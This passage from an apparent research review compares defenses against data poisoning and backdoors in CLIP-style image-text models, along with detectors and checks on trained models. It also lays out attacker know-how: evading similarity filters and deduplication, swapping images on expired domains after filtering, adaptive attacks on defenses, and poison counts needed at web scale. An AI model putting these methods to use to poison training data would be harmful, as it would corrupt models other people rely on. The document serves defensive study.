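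Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every attack and dataset, as a real defender would have to. SafeCLIP also stopped targeted and patch attacks on a Transformer, and three kinds of multi-trigger attack on COCO. SafeCLIP was less effective at high poison rates. On 1 million pairs, the attack succeeded on one target in 16 at a 0.1% poison rate, and at 0.5% the early steps no longer separated most of the poison from the clean data.

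### Does RoCLIP cost nothing?

RoCLIP reduced zero-shot accuracy in the 2023 paper's own results, although the paper says the method doesn't harm performance. The average over ten test datasets fell from 10.4% to 9.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%. Average linear-probe accuracy rose from 48.8% to 54.7%, but the ordinary CLIP in that comparison was trained without augmentation.

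The 2024 paper reports much larger losses on CC3M. Averaged over the same ten datasets, RoCLIP lost 9.7 points of zero-shot accuracy and 8.3 points of linear-probe accuracy. On ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy was 19.4% for ordinary CLIP, 5.8% for RoCLIP and 18.2% for SafeCLIP.

The comparison wasn't equal, however, because ordinary CLIP and SafeCLIP trained for 48 epochs and RoCLIP for only 24. RoCLIP also matched captions every second epoch instead of every third. CIFAR-10 results from both papers help separate the effects of these differences.

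| Model | Training pairs | Epochs | Matching epochs | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 1 million | 24 | none | 34.9% | 70.5% |
| RoCLIP | 1 million | 24 | every third | 30.1% | 79.0% |
| RoCLIP | 1 million | 24 | every second | 21.3% | 69.7% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 3 million | 48 | none | 48.2% | 77.8% |
| RoCLIP | 3 million | 24 | every second | 24.2% | 67.1% |
| SafeCLIP | 3 million | 48 | none | 54.7% | 78.3% |

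On 1 million pairs, where both models trained for 24 epochs, matching in every second epoch lowered zero-shot accuracy by 13.6 points. The gap on 3 million pairs was 24 points. More frequent matching therefore explains a good part of that gap, and shorter training probably explains much of the rest.

Yang and colleagues needed the higher frequency to withstand a poison rate of 0.05%, and they stopped training early because longer training makes RoCLIP models much easier to poison. If RoCLIP only protects models that stop training early, the accuracy lost by stopping early should be counted against it. A defender who expects a poison rate near 0.005% could use the milder setting and lose less accuracy, but would have to accept the 12.5% targeted ASR.

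SafeCLIP's own accuracy looks better supported. On average, it gained 0.9 points over ordinary CLIP in zero-shot classification and 0.5 under a linear probe. Gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 offset small losses on ImageNet and some other datasets. But SafeCLIP augments its safe pairs, and there is again no ordinary model with the same augmentation to compare it with. A second comparison, on 1 million pairs, is even less fair. Its accuracies for the undefended model exactly match those in the RoCLIP paper, so they probably come from a 24-epoch run, while SafeCLIP trained for at least 48.

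### OTCCLIP compares image regions with words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both assess a pair by a single similarity score between the whole image and the whole caption. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that this misses details that could reveal a mismatched pair. Their method, OTCCLIP, takes captions from a pool as RoCLIP does, but chooses them by comparing parts of the image with individual words.

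It uses optimal transport, a way to find the cheapest match between two sets of things. The image encoder produces a vector for each region of the picture, and the text encoder produces one for each word or piece of a word. Matching region u with word v costs 1 − s_uv, where s_uv is their similarity. The distance between an image x and a caption t is the lowest possible total cost,

$$
d(x,t)=\min_{F}\sum_{u,v}F_{uv}\,(1-s_{uv})
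$$

where F_uv is the share of region u assigned to word v. No share may be negative, and the plan must use up every region and every word.

Suppose a photo has two regions, a dog and some sand, and a caption has the words "dog" and "beach". If the distance is 0.2 between the dog and "dog" and 0.3 between the sand and "beach", and each match carries half the weight, the overall distance is 0.25. For a second caption with the words "ripe" and "banana", every match might have a distance between 0.7 and 0.9, and the best plan would give an overall distance of about 0.75. The method therefore assigns the photo the first caption, which has the smaller overall distance.

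OTCCLIP also adds two losses. The first lowers the transport cost between each image and its matched caption. The second compares an image's regions with themselves and a caption's words with themselves. This second loss is puzzling, because a set has zero transport cost to itself when every item stays in place. It can probably affect training only through the approximation used to find the transport plan. Removing it lowered zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points and slightly raised it on ImageNet.

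Zhang and colleagues trained OTCCLIP for 32 epochs on 1 million CC3M pairs and retested the two older defenses. The table compares their ASRs with those in the 2024 SafeCLIP paper, which also used 1 million pairs.

| Attack | RoCLIP in 2024 | RoCLIP retested | SafeCLIP in 2024 | SafeCLIP retested | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 0% | 56.25% | 0% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Patch | 0% | 11.72% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
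| Clean-label | 0% | 5.31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 0% | 23.71% | 0% | 5.47% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 0% | 26.27% | 0% | 3.43% | 0% |

RoCLIP did far worse in the retest. A higher poison rate might explain this, but the retest paper gives two rates for targeted poisoning, 0.05% in one sentence and 0.5% a few lines later. Even at 0.5%, the original RoCLIP paper reported an attack success rate of zero. RoCLIP may also have trained for more than the recommended 24 epochs in the retest, which would make it more vulnerable, but the retest paper doesn't give the number of epochs.

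The undefended results add to the doubt because three of the five ASRs are identical to those in the SafeCLIP paper, which used poison rates of 0.05% and 0.15%. If Zhang and colleagues took them from there, their table mixes results from different poison rates.

OTCCLIP's accuracy gains are also hard to judge. Its average zero-shot accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 11.7% for SafeCLIP, 10.4% for ordinary CLIP and 9.3% for RoCLIP. But the rows for ordinary CLIP and RoCLIP repeat the 2023 paper's figures exactly, and RoCLIP's come from the milder setting with matching in every third epoch. The table therefore pairs RoCLIP's accuracy from one setting with its ASR from another. The models also trained for different numbers of epochs.

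The best evidence for transport matching is a test in the paper itself. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary similarity and changed nothing else, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 10.5% to 8.6%. The targeted attack success rate rose from 0% to 12.5%, but that is probably two images out of 16 and could be chance. Transport matching therefore seems to help accuracy, but its benefit for security is less certain.

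*Semantic Shield* (2024) also relies on fine-grained alignment between images and text. It outperformed CleanCLIP on COCO image-text retrieval with 100 triggered images, whereas the tests above measured classification.

### Poisoning through better captions

Each of these defenses relies on a mismatch between the poisoned image and its caption. *ToxicTextCLIP* attacks by improving the captions, and its tests include RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP.

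Among captions that name the target class, the attacker favors those whose background also fits it. If the class is hare, for example, a snowy field fits but a kitchen table doesn't. The attacker then generates more captions with a language model that also takes the matching images as input, producing a larger set concentrated around the target class. The same tools supply captions for the text backdoor described earlier, whose trigger is either a word or a sentence.

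The targeted attack used 24 images with 35 captions each, for a total of 840 poisoned pairs among 1 million. The pairs for each image made up 0.0035% of the data. The word trigger needed 100 pairs, a poison rate of 0.01%, and the sentence trigger used 50 images. The table shows the results on CC3M, plus one row for YFCC15M.

| Attack | Measure | No defense | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
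| Targeted, ordinary captions | ASR | 62.50% | 33.33% | 45.83% | 25.00% |
| Targeted, improved captions | ASR | 95.83% | 70.83% | 75.00% | 64.17% |
| Targeted, improved captions (YFCC15M) | ASR | 91.67% | 75.00% | 83.33% | 54.17% |
| Word trigger | Hit@1 | 92.66% | 48.21% | 90.66% | 29.72% |
| Sentence trigger | Hit@1 | 98.68% | 91.15% | 86.63% | 60.96% |

SafeCLIP did best in every row, but more than half of the targeted attacks with improved captions still succeeded. CleanCLIP, applied after training as usual, barely affected the word trigger.

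The first row may be the most worrying for defenders because it involves no new attack. With ordinary captions, poisoning succeeded on eight of 24 targets against RoCLIP and six against SafeCLIP. The RoCLIP paper reported at most two of 16 on CC3M, and the SafeCLIP paper reported none or one.

The training schedule may account for part of this. The RoCLIP and SafeCLIP models trained for only ten epochs, compared with 24 and 48 in the original papers. SafeCLIP spends about six epochs on its early steps, so if the ten epochs include those, only about four were left for the main training. The paper also doesn't report how often RoCLIP matched captions. A retest with the original schedules would settle whether the defenses or the settings caused the failure.

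RoCLIP may also have done poorly because the model learned the attack before caption matching began. RoCLIP's published algorithm first borrows captions in epoch K, so with K at 3 it starts in the third epoch. In undefended training, the targeted attack reached an ASR of 50% by the second. The closest caption to an attacked image may therefore already name the attacker's class when matching starts, and matching would reinforce the false link. Matching in the first epoch wouldn't help much either, since an untrained model chooses captions almost at random. SafeCLIP's separate training avoids this problem, which fits its better results here.

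Zhang and colleagues also found RoCLIP much weaker than its original paper did, so two groups independent of the one that proposed it have now reached that conclusion. The evidence on SafeCLIP is mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured ASRs of at most 6.25% on CC3M pairs, but on COCO they measured 25% for targeted poisoning and 36.67% for Blended. More than half of the improved-caption attacks in *ToxicTextCLIP* also succeeded against SafeCLIP. Only the group that proposed OTCCLIP has tested it so far.

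### What the defenses add to training time

RoCLIP adds the least overhead. In the 2023 tests on 100,000 pairs, it increased training time by about 6%, from 506 to 539 seconds, and memory use by a similar share. Augmentation accounted for nearly all of the extra time, since training with augmentation alone took 537 seconds.

Yang and colleagues put SafeCLIP's overhead at about 30%. In a 32-epoch run, it adds 9.55 epochs: five of separate training, one at a low learning rate, 0.35 to fit the mixture model, and 0.1 in each of the 32 epochs to update the safe set. For the 48 epochs of their main experiments, the same calculation gives 23%.

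This assumes that an epoch of SafeCLIP takes no longer than an epoch of ordinary CLIP, which Zhang and colleagues dispute. They measured 1 hour 23 minutes per epoch for RoCLIP, 2 hours 7 minutes for OTCCLIP and 4 hours 11 minutes for SafeCLIP. They attribute SafeCLIP's time to the risky pairs, about three-quarters of the data, which must pass through the encoders along with their altered copies. This is plausible, though a different implementation could also produce a large gap. By their measurements, an epoch of SafeCLIP takes three times as long as an epoch of RoCLIP, which would be a serious obstacle for anyone training on hundreds of millions of pairs.

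OTCCLIP's extra time comes from matching images with captions. With batches of 256 images and a pool of 10,000 captions, OTCCLIP solves 2.56 million small transport problems for each batch in a matching epoch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit its use on very large datasets.

### Attackers who know the defense

All three defenses come with a test against an attacker who knows how they work, but the tests are fairly weak.

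Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP on classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs or sharks and goldfish, so that a poisoned image might be matched with a caption from the attacker's class by accident. They used 15 poisoned image-caption pairs from eight such pairs of classes and report that RoCLIP still worked. An attacker who knows the algorithm could do more, such as trying to establish the false link before the first matching epoch or adding many captions of the target class so that the pool always contains some.

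The SafeCLIP paper tests an attack on the method's separate training of images. The attacker puts triggers on images of the target class and leaves their captions truthful, hoping that the image encoder will learn to group the trigger with that class. SafeCLIP placed 94.5% of these images in the risky set, and the ASR under a linear probe was 0% at poison rates of up to 0.15%. The paper also argues, without testing this, that poisoned images that blend gradually from one class into another would be no more dangerous than ordinary targeted poisoning.

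Neither test targets the similarity ranking of pairs, the step SafeCLIP depends on most. An attacker could design a trigger that already scores as somewhat similar to the target caption under a separate, public CLIP model. If that similarity carried over to the victim's model, the poisoned pairs would score high after the early steps and enter the safe set.

Zhang and colleagues tried an attack of this kind on OTCCLIP. They adjusted the trigger over 100 rounds to reduce the transport distance between each patched image and its false caption, and the ASR was 0% on both COCO and Visual Genome. This is the most relevant of the three tests, but the paper doesn't report how well the adjusted trigger works on an undefended model, so the 0% may be due to an ineffective trigger rather than to OTCCLIP.

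*BadCLIP++* tests its attack against 19 defenses, including RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. But the attack poisons a model during fine-tuning, and those two defenses were designed to keep a model trained from scratch from learning a false link. It would be a much better test to add the attack's optimized triggers to a pretraining set at a poison rate of 0.01% and run SafeCLIP on its original schedule.

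## Can poisoned pairs be found and removed from the training set?

RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP all train on the poisoned dataset and try to limit what the model learns from it. The alternative is to delete the poisoned pairs first and then train as usual. People who build web-scale datasets already delete most of what a crawler finds, which removes some of the poison.

### What ordinary curation catches

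Curators filter web pairs because many are useless for training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* lists captions that don't match their images, boilerplate text, spam, duplicates and unsafe content.

The main filter drops every pair whose image-text similarity, as measured by an existing CLIP model, falls below a threshold. LAION-400M used a threshold of 0.3. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the English part of LAION-5B used 0.28, and the full dataset kept fewer than 6 billion of about 50 billion pairs. Curators choose these thresholds for accuracy, not security. *DataComp* compared filters by training models on the filtered data. In one test, keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity gave an ImageNet accuracy of 57.8%, compared with 55.3% for LAION's rules.

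A patched dog captioned as a banana is also a mismatched pair, so the same filter tends to catch it. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similarity filter on 100,000 CC3M pairs. The filter removed 97.4% of the poisoned pairs in a patch attack and all of them in targeted poisoning, along with just under 5% of the clean pairs. These percentages fit a filter that drops the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs, with about 500 patched pairs in the data. LAION's filter is far stricter, so an attacker who posts such pairs before the crawl should lose most of them. An attacker who buys expired domains avoids the filter by swapping the images after filtering. Whoever downloads the dataset could close that gap by filtering it again.

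Most pretraining experiments add poison to an already filtered dataset, so they better represent an attacker who buys domains the dataset links to than one who posts new web pages.

The filter misses poison whose image and caption agree. In a clean-label attack, the image does show a banana, and adding a small patch should barely change the similarity. In Li and colleagues' tests, the filter caught only 26% of the BadCLIP++ pairs and 1% of the pairs from the concept-confusion attack, whose trigger is an ordinary visual concept. *CLIP-CID* (2024) notes that images containing visible text often score high, so an attacker might also print the target's name in the image. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) describes a remedy, T-MARS, which masks any text in the image before computing the score.

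Fluent captions are less of an obstacle to filtering. *ToxicTextCLIP* keeps its captions grammatical and plausible to evade detection, which should defeat a spam filter, but the similarity filter still removed 93.7% of its poisoned pairs. However, *SafeCLIP* points out that such a filter needs a clean CLIP model and that the right threshold varies by attack.

Deduplication, the other common step, stops a model from training on the same picture repeatedly. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. Some tools compare files, while SemDeDup compares embeddings, so it also finds pictures that are very similar but not identical.

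Targeted poisoning is vulnerable to deduplication because the attacker plants many copies of one image. The copies have different captions, so a tool that compares only images keeps just one poisoned pair, while a tool that also requires matching captions keeps them all. A backdoor attack uses many different photos that share only a small patch, so deduplication should remove almost none of them.

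Safety filters that work from lists of known material don't help either. The clean-up that produced Re-LAION-5B compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes and removed 2,236 links, but a newly made poisoned image isn't on any such list.

### Searching for isolated images

Huang and colleagues designed their 2025 detector specifically for poison. It works in four steps:

1. Train a CLIP-style model on the untrusted dataset, poison included.
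2. For each image, draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and embed their images and captions.
3. Score how isolated the image is compared with its nearest neighbors in that batch.
4. Delete the pairs with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch on the rest.

A backdoored model can help find the poisoned pairs in its training set because it places triggered images close together and far from clean ones. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains an average of 0.2 poisoned pairs, so a triggered image seldom shares a batch with another one. Its nearest neighbors in the batch are therefore usually clean images some distance away, whereas an ordinary dog photo usually has other dog photos nearby.

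The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, turns this into a number:

$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}
$$

Here q is the image under test, NN_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbors, and k-dist is the distance from a point to its own k-th nearest neighbor. Huang and colleagues set k to 16.

In this example, k is 2 and the distances are invented. A patched dog lies 0.9 from its second-nearest neighbor, and its two neighbors lie 0.5 and 0.6 from theirs. Its score is (0.9/0.5 + 0.9/0.6) / 2 = 1.65. An ordinary dog photo might lie 0.5 from its second-nearest neighbor, and its neighbors 0.5 and 0.4 from theirs, which gives a score of 1.13. A photo of a rare orchid might also lie 0.9 from its second-nearest neighbor, but if its neighbors are similarly isolated, at 0.9 and 1.0, its score is only 0.95. Dividing by the neighbors'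 distances keeps the detector from flagging every unusual subject.

Huang and colleagues compare each image with a random batch because comparing it with the whole dataset would take too much computation. The method may also fail without the batch, because in the full CC3M data the 16 nearest neighbors of a triggered image would probably be other triggered images, so the image would no longer look isolated.

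### How well the scores separate poison from clean data

Huang and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows SLOF's AUC on CC3M with two image encoders and on CC12M with a ResNet-50. The last column shows the AUC of SafeCLIP's step for separating safe pairs from risky ones, on CC3M with a ResNet-50.

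| Attack | SLOF, ResNet-50 | SLOF, ViT-B/16 | SLOF, CC12M | SafeCLIP's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.86% | 96.42% | 99.50% | 83.42% |
| Clean-label patch | 97.10% | 71.48% | 89.73% | 46.93% |
| Nashville filter | 99.61% | 97.71% | 99.85% | 46.37% |
| WaNet | 99.85% | 96.59% | 99.66% | 85.82% |
| Blended | 99.88% | 88.43% | 99.83% | 57.01% |
| SIG | 99.69% | 97.33% | 99.67% | 82.15% |
| BLTO | 99.86% | 94.36% | not tested | 84.25% |
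| Three triggers, one target | 99.66% | 96.59% | 99.84% | 80.98% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 98.74% | 86.16% | 99.30% | 78.10% |
| Targeted poisoning | 99.96% | 98.51% | 99.98% | 81.71% |

With a ResNet-50, SLOF ranks nearly all the poisoned pairs near the top, and the result holds on CC12M for every attack except the clean-label one. On RedCaps, the AUC was 93.74% for the patch attack and 89.25% for the clean-label attack.

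The clean-label result on the ViT-B/16, 71.48%, is by far the weakest. The attack succeeded on only 19% of test images there, so the model may barely have learned the trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because WaNet succeeded even less often on the same encoder and SLOF still reached 96.59%. Clean-label poison is probably harder to find because a patched banana image with a banana caption has ordinary banana images as neighbors. Huang and colleagues suggest running the detector with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data.

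A simpler score, the distance to the 16th neighbor with no division, worked better than SLOF for five of the ten attacks on the ViT-B/16. For Blended it reached 99.68%.

SafeCLIP's step does much worse by this measure, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because SafeCLIP only needs the pairs it first selects as safe to be clean, not a good ranking of the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues report that on 1 million pairs, this step cut the poison rate from 0.05% to 0.000375% within the safe set. Results after full training are more informative. When Huang and colleagues trained SafeCLIP on their poisoned data, the ASR was 0% for the patch, 19.9% for the clean-label attack, 53.6% for Blended and 100% for targeted poisoning. The three nonzero rates are far above those in the SafeCLIP paper, though the 100% is based on a single image.

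Sparse neighborhoods don't fully explain how SLOF behaves at higher poison rates. At 5%, a batch would hold about 100 triggered images, more than enough to fill all 16 neighbor slots, yet the AUC for the patch was still 99.87%. It fell to 63% at 10%, and raising k to 256 restored it to 99.99%. Something besides sparsity must help detection at the intermediate rates, though these rates matter little for an attacker on the web.

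### Deleting a tenth of the data

Huang and colleagues then scored the CC3M pairs with DAO, a refinement of SLOF with nearly identical AUCs on this encoder. They deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. The ASR fell to zero for the patch, the clean-label attack and targeted poisoning, and to 0.6% or less for WaNet, Blended, SIG and three triggers with one target. It was still 9.6% for the Nashville filter and 15% for three triggers with three targets. Clean accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. When they added self-supervised losses to the retraining, no attack had an ASR above 0.3%.

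Scoring CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. The defense also requires two training runs, a first one that takes about 100 GPU-hours and another for the final model, so it roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

Their test against an informed attacker is of limited use because it assumes the attacker can change the training loss, and an attacker who only plants pairs can't. They added the poisoned images' SLOF scores to the loss to make the poison harder to detect, and the AUC rose to 100%. A more realistic attacker would choose images and captions that place the triggered images near clean ones, as in a clean-label attack.

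### A hundred clean pairs for each poisoned one

Poisoned pairs are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags clean data. If r is the poison rate, TPR the share of poisoned pairs that the detector flags and FPR the share of clean pairs that it flags, then

$$
\frac{\text{clean pairs flagged}}{\text{poisoned pairs flagged}}=\frac{1-r}{r}\times\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}}
$$

Suppose 100 of 1 million pairs are poisoned, a rate of 0.01%, and a detector finds all of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would also flag 9,999 clean pairs, or about 100 for each poisoned one.

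AUC doesn't measure this, because it averages over all thresholds and doesn't depend on the poison rate. Huang and colleagues also report SLOF's false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the poison. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Attack and encoder | Poison rate | AUC | False-positive rate | Clean pairs lost per poisoned pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 99.88% | 0.03% | 0.3 |
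| Patch, ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 99.86% | 0.25% | 26 |
| Clean-label, ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 97.10% | 11.23% | 169 |
| Patch, ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 96.42% | 22.91% | 241 |
| Clean-label, ViT-B/16 | 0.07% | 71.48% | 79.08% | about 1,190 |

The first two AUCs are almost equal, but filtering out the patch discards about 80 times as many clean pairs for each poisoned pair removed. Part of the difference comes from the patch's lower poison rate, and part from the false-positive rate.

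A real defender can't choose these thresholds, because finding the one that catches 95% of the poison requires knowing which pairs are poisoned. Deleting a fixed 10% of CC3M, as Huang and colleagues did, removes about 230,000 pairs to get rid of 230 poisoned ones.

Removing that many pairs did little harm in their experiments, partly because many of the outliers were junk, such as notices that an image is no longer available. But accuracy on rare subjects could fall without much change in average ImageNet accuracy, and Li and colleagues warn that unusual but legitimate pairs can also get extreme scores. A flag is also weak evidence against whoever supplied the pair, since only about one flagged pair in 27 is poisoned in the patch example with a ResNet-50.

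### When another group tested the detector

In Li and colleagues' comparison, Huang and colleagues' detector flagged 4.8% of the patched pairs and 4.95% of the clean ones, so it did no better than deleting pairs at random. For targeted poisoning, it flagged nothing.

The setup may explain the detector's failure. Li and colleagues assume that the defender filters the data before training any model on it. If they ran the detector on embeddings from a clean CLIP model, a patched dog image would sit among other dog images and wouldn't look isolated. Their dataset was also much smaller, at 100,000 pairs. Rerunning the detector on embeddings from a model trained on the poisoned data would show whether the detector or the setup was responsible.

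Their own method, TraceGuard, uses a clean public CLIP model and compares pairs with one another. For each pair, it finds the ten images most similar to the pair's image and measures how well their captions agree with the pair's own:

$$
\text{support}=\frac{\langle T,T_1\rangle+\langle T,T_2\rangle+\dots+\langle T,T_{10}\rangle}{10}
$$

T is the embedding of the pair's own caption, and T₁ to T₁₀ are those of the ten nearest images' captions. The patched dog's nearest images are dogs with captions about dogs, so its banana caption gives a low value. There are five other features, including the same comparison in the opposite direction, a count of repeated phrases, and a test of whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better. TraceGuard ranks the pairs in several ways, looks for pairs near the top of more than one ranking, and decides how many to delete based on how much the rankings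 agree.

It removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data across 19 attacks, some of them on other kinds of model. Against the ordinary patch, it was only slightly better than the plain similarity filter. It improved more on plausible pairs, catching 99.6% of the concept-confusion poison and all of the BadCLIP++ poison.

Detecting most of the poisoned pairs doesn't always stop the attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP pairs, yet the attack success rate rose slightly after filtering, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, deleting only the detected poisoned pairs left the success rate at 79%, while deleting every poisoned pair lowered it to 1.6%.

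TraceGuard's reliability at low poison rates is uncertain. The percentages in the main comparison imply 300 BadCLIP++ pairs among 100,000, a rate of 0.3%, and TraceGuard caught them all. But when Li and colleagues varied the rate, TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four nonzero rates they tried below 5%. These two results are hard to reconcile. Even 0.3% is 30 times the 0.01% that can be enough for a patch-triggered attack. Defenders also can't use TraceGuard to determine whether an attack has taken place, because it deleted 5 to 10% of the pairs in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% of those in a mixed one.

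### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on the original CC3M data, with no poison added, and inspected the top-ranked images by hand. These included the 798 near-identical birthday-cake pictures described earlier. They make up about 0.03% of the pairs, so a batch of 2,048 contains 0.7 of them on average. Each picture therefore looks isolated even though the dataset holds hundreds of copies. Deduplicating by image would have removed nearly all of them.

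The search that recovered a trigger from these pictures minimizes the following quantity, with the sign of the first term corrected (the printed formula would push images away from the caption):

$$
-\operatorname{sim}\left(f(x'),T\right)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\left(\mathrm{TV}(m)+\mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\right)
$$

where x′ is a photo with the pattern Δ applied through the mask m, f is the image encoder, and T is the embedding of the birthday-cake caption. The second term keeps the mask small, and the TV terms keep the mask and the pattern smooth. The recovered patterns had ASRs of 92.38% on Huang and colleagues' own CC3M model and 98.92% on the public OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M.

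To check that the search wasn't just exploiting general weaknesses, Huang and colleagues also ran it twice with the caption "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns reached 45.37% and 13.09%. The gap between these results and the birthday-cake result supports their interpretation, but the comparison wasn't equal, because the birthday-cake search started from one of the actual cake pictures and the shark searches started from random noise. A photo with a recognizable cake pasted onto it may match a caption about a cake for ordinary reasons. Starting the shark search from a real shark photo, or training a model on CC3M without the 798 pictures, would be a stronger test. The evidence for the public model is also less direct, because the count of 798 comes from CC3M and that model was trained on CC12M.

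### Checks on a finished model

Someone who downloads a trained model usually can't inspect its training data. Two kinds of check remain, and they need different access.

A model-level check looks for signs of a backdoor in the network itself. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose one called AMDET, which detects only backdoors in the text encoder. They observed that a text trigger makes the encoder represent every word of a sentence in nearly the same way, so AMDET searches for an input that has this effect. It needs the model's full parameters, a related model that the defender assumes is clean, and about 4,000 sentences, but none of the training data. A scan takes about five and a half minutes on one consumer GPU.

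Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 3,600 models, half of them backdoored. It found 89% of the backdoored models, and 92% of the models it flagged were backdoored. The results for CLIP imply that AMDET flags about 13% of clean models, so if one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about one flagged model in 15 would be backdoored. Wang and colleagues also found a naturally occurring trigger in OpenAI's official CLIP, and AMDET needs an extra test to tell such triggers from planted ones. The backdoors in their tests came from attackers who controlled the training loss, not from poisoned web data.

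Test-time checks examine each incoming image instead. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) needs only the embeddings that the model returns, plus class descriptions written by a language model. It compares each image with accurate descriptions of every class and with class names followed by irrelevant sentences. The two sets of similarities differ noticeably for a clean image but less for a triggered one, because the trigger ties the image to the target and carries little other meaning. The system can then reject images for which the difference is small.

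*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces CLIPGuard, which tries to repair the image. It masks one part of the image at a time, finds the regions that change the embedding most, and paints over the suspicious ones. It needs only embeddings and similarity scores from the model under test, though it runs its own segmentation and inpainting models. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it cut a patch attack's success rate from 93.2% to 4.1%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 61.6% to 57.3%. At the recommended setting, it takes about one second per image.

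The attacks in that study poisoned at least 5% of the fine-tuning images, and 10% in the main tests, so we can learn little from them about backdoors from web-scale poisoning. The comparison with other defenses is also doubtful. For a "physical" trigger, the paper gives ASRs of 99.8% with no defense, 62.3% after CleanCLIP and 42.4% after PAR, the same three figures that Singh and colleagues reported for their striped patch at a poison rate of 0.5%.

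## Do experiments on small datasets predict what happens at web scale?

Researchers have trained most poisoned CLIP-style models on 3 million image-text pairs or fewer, whereas OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million. The small experiments give good reason to think that a patch backdoor doesn't require poisoning a fixed percentage of the data. They are much weaker evidence of how many poisoned pairs an attacker would need in a dataset of 400 million, where plausible estimates range from a few hundred to 40,000.

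### Rate, count or something between

If success depends on the poison rate, an attacker needs twice as many pairs when the dataset doubles. If it depends on the poison count, the same number works at any size. Both are special cases of a power law,

$$
k(N)=k_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^a
$$

where k(N) is the poison count that reaches some chosen ASR on a dataset of N pairs, and k₀ is the count that reaches it on a smaller dataset of N₀ pairs. Only the count matters if a is 0, and only the rate matters if a is 1. If a is 0.5, a dataset 100 times as large needs ten times as many poisoned pairs, at a tenth of the rate. A negative a would mean that larger datasets are easier to poison, and an a above 1 would mean that the attacker needs a growing share of the data.

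A dataset of 400 million pairs is 133 times as large as one of 3 million. The table applies that factor to three results on CC3M: 300 poisoned pairs gave Carlini and Terzis a backdoor ASR of about 50%, 75 gave Bansal and colleagues 95%, and three made targeted poisoning work 40% of the time.

| Exponent a | From 300 pairs | From 75 pairs | From 3 pairs (targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 (0.000075%) | 75 | 3 |
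| 0.5 | 3,460 (0.0009%) | 870 | 35 |
| 1 | 40,000 (0.01%) | 10,000 | 400 |

The exponent a matters far more than the starting point. The two backdoor columns differ by a factor of 4, while the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 133. Whether an attack is feasible could also depend on the exponent. All the expired domains in LAION-400M hold roughly 1,300 images with banana captions, which would be enough for a banana backdoor if a were 0 but not if it were 1. With a starting point of 300 pairs, they would be enough only if a were no higher than about 0.3.

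### A fixed count in a growing dataset

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis ran the most direct test of dataset size. They planted 300 poisoned pairs in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, so the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. The backdoor was about equally strong throughout. With 75 poisoned pairs, it was as strong in datasets of up to 1 million pairs but weaker at 2 and 3 million. They trained eight models per setting, always put the patch in the same corner, and measured the z-score rather than the attack success rate.

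They concluded that a larger dataset doesn't prevent the attack. The flat result for 300 pairs supports this less than it seems to, because we would see the same result if the backdoor needed a fixed poison rate. That rate would have to lie between 0.00375% and 0.0075%, since 75 pairs were enough in a dataset of 1 million but not in one of 2 million. The 300 pairs never fell below 0.01%, so they should have worked in every dataset tested.

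The predictions differ only for datasets larger than 3 million pairs. If a is 1, the effect of 300 poisoned pairs should start to weaken somewhere between 4 and 8 million pairs, and if a is 0.5, between 16 and 32 million. The experiment stopped just short of these sizes, so it can't distinguish the two values. It does provide evidence against an exponent of exactly 0, because 75 poisoned pairs were enough at 1 million and too few at 3 million.

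Huang and colleagues later backdoored models trained on CC12M, and the patch still worked more than 96% of the time. This result doesn't settle the question either, because they kept the poison rate at 0.01%, so the number of poisoned examples grew with the dataset.

A different problem at the low end of the size range is that models get few updates. Thirty epochs on 50,000 pairs, in batches of 1,024, come to only about 1,500 updates, compared with 88,000 on 3 million pairs. A model trained so briefly can barely classify ImageNet. Its high z-score means that patched images cluster together, but the score may be a poor guide to which label they get.

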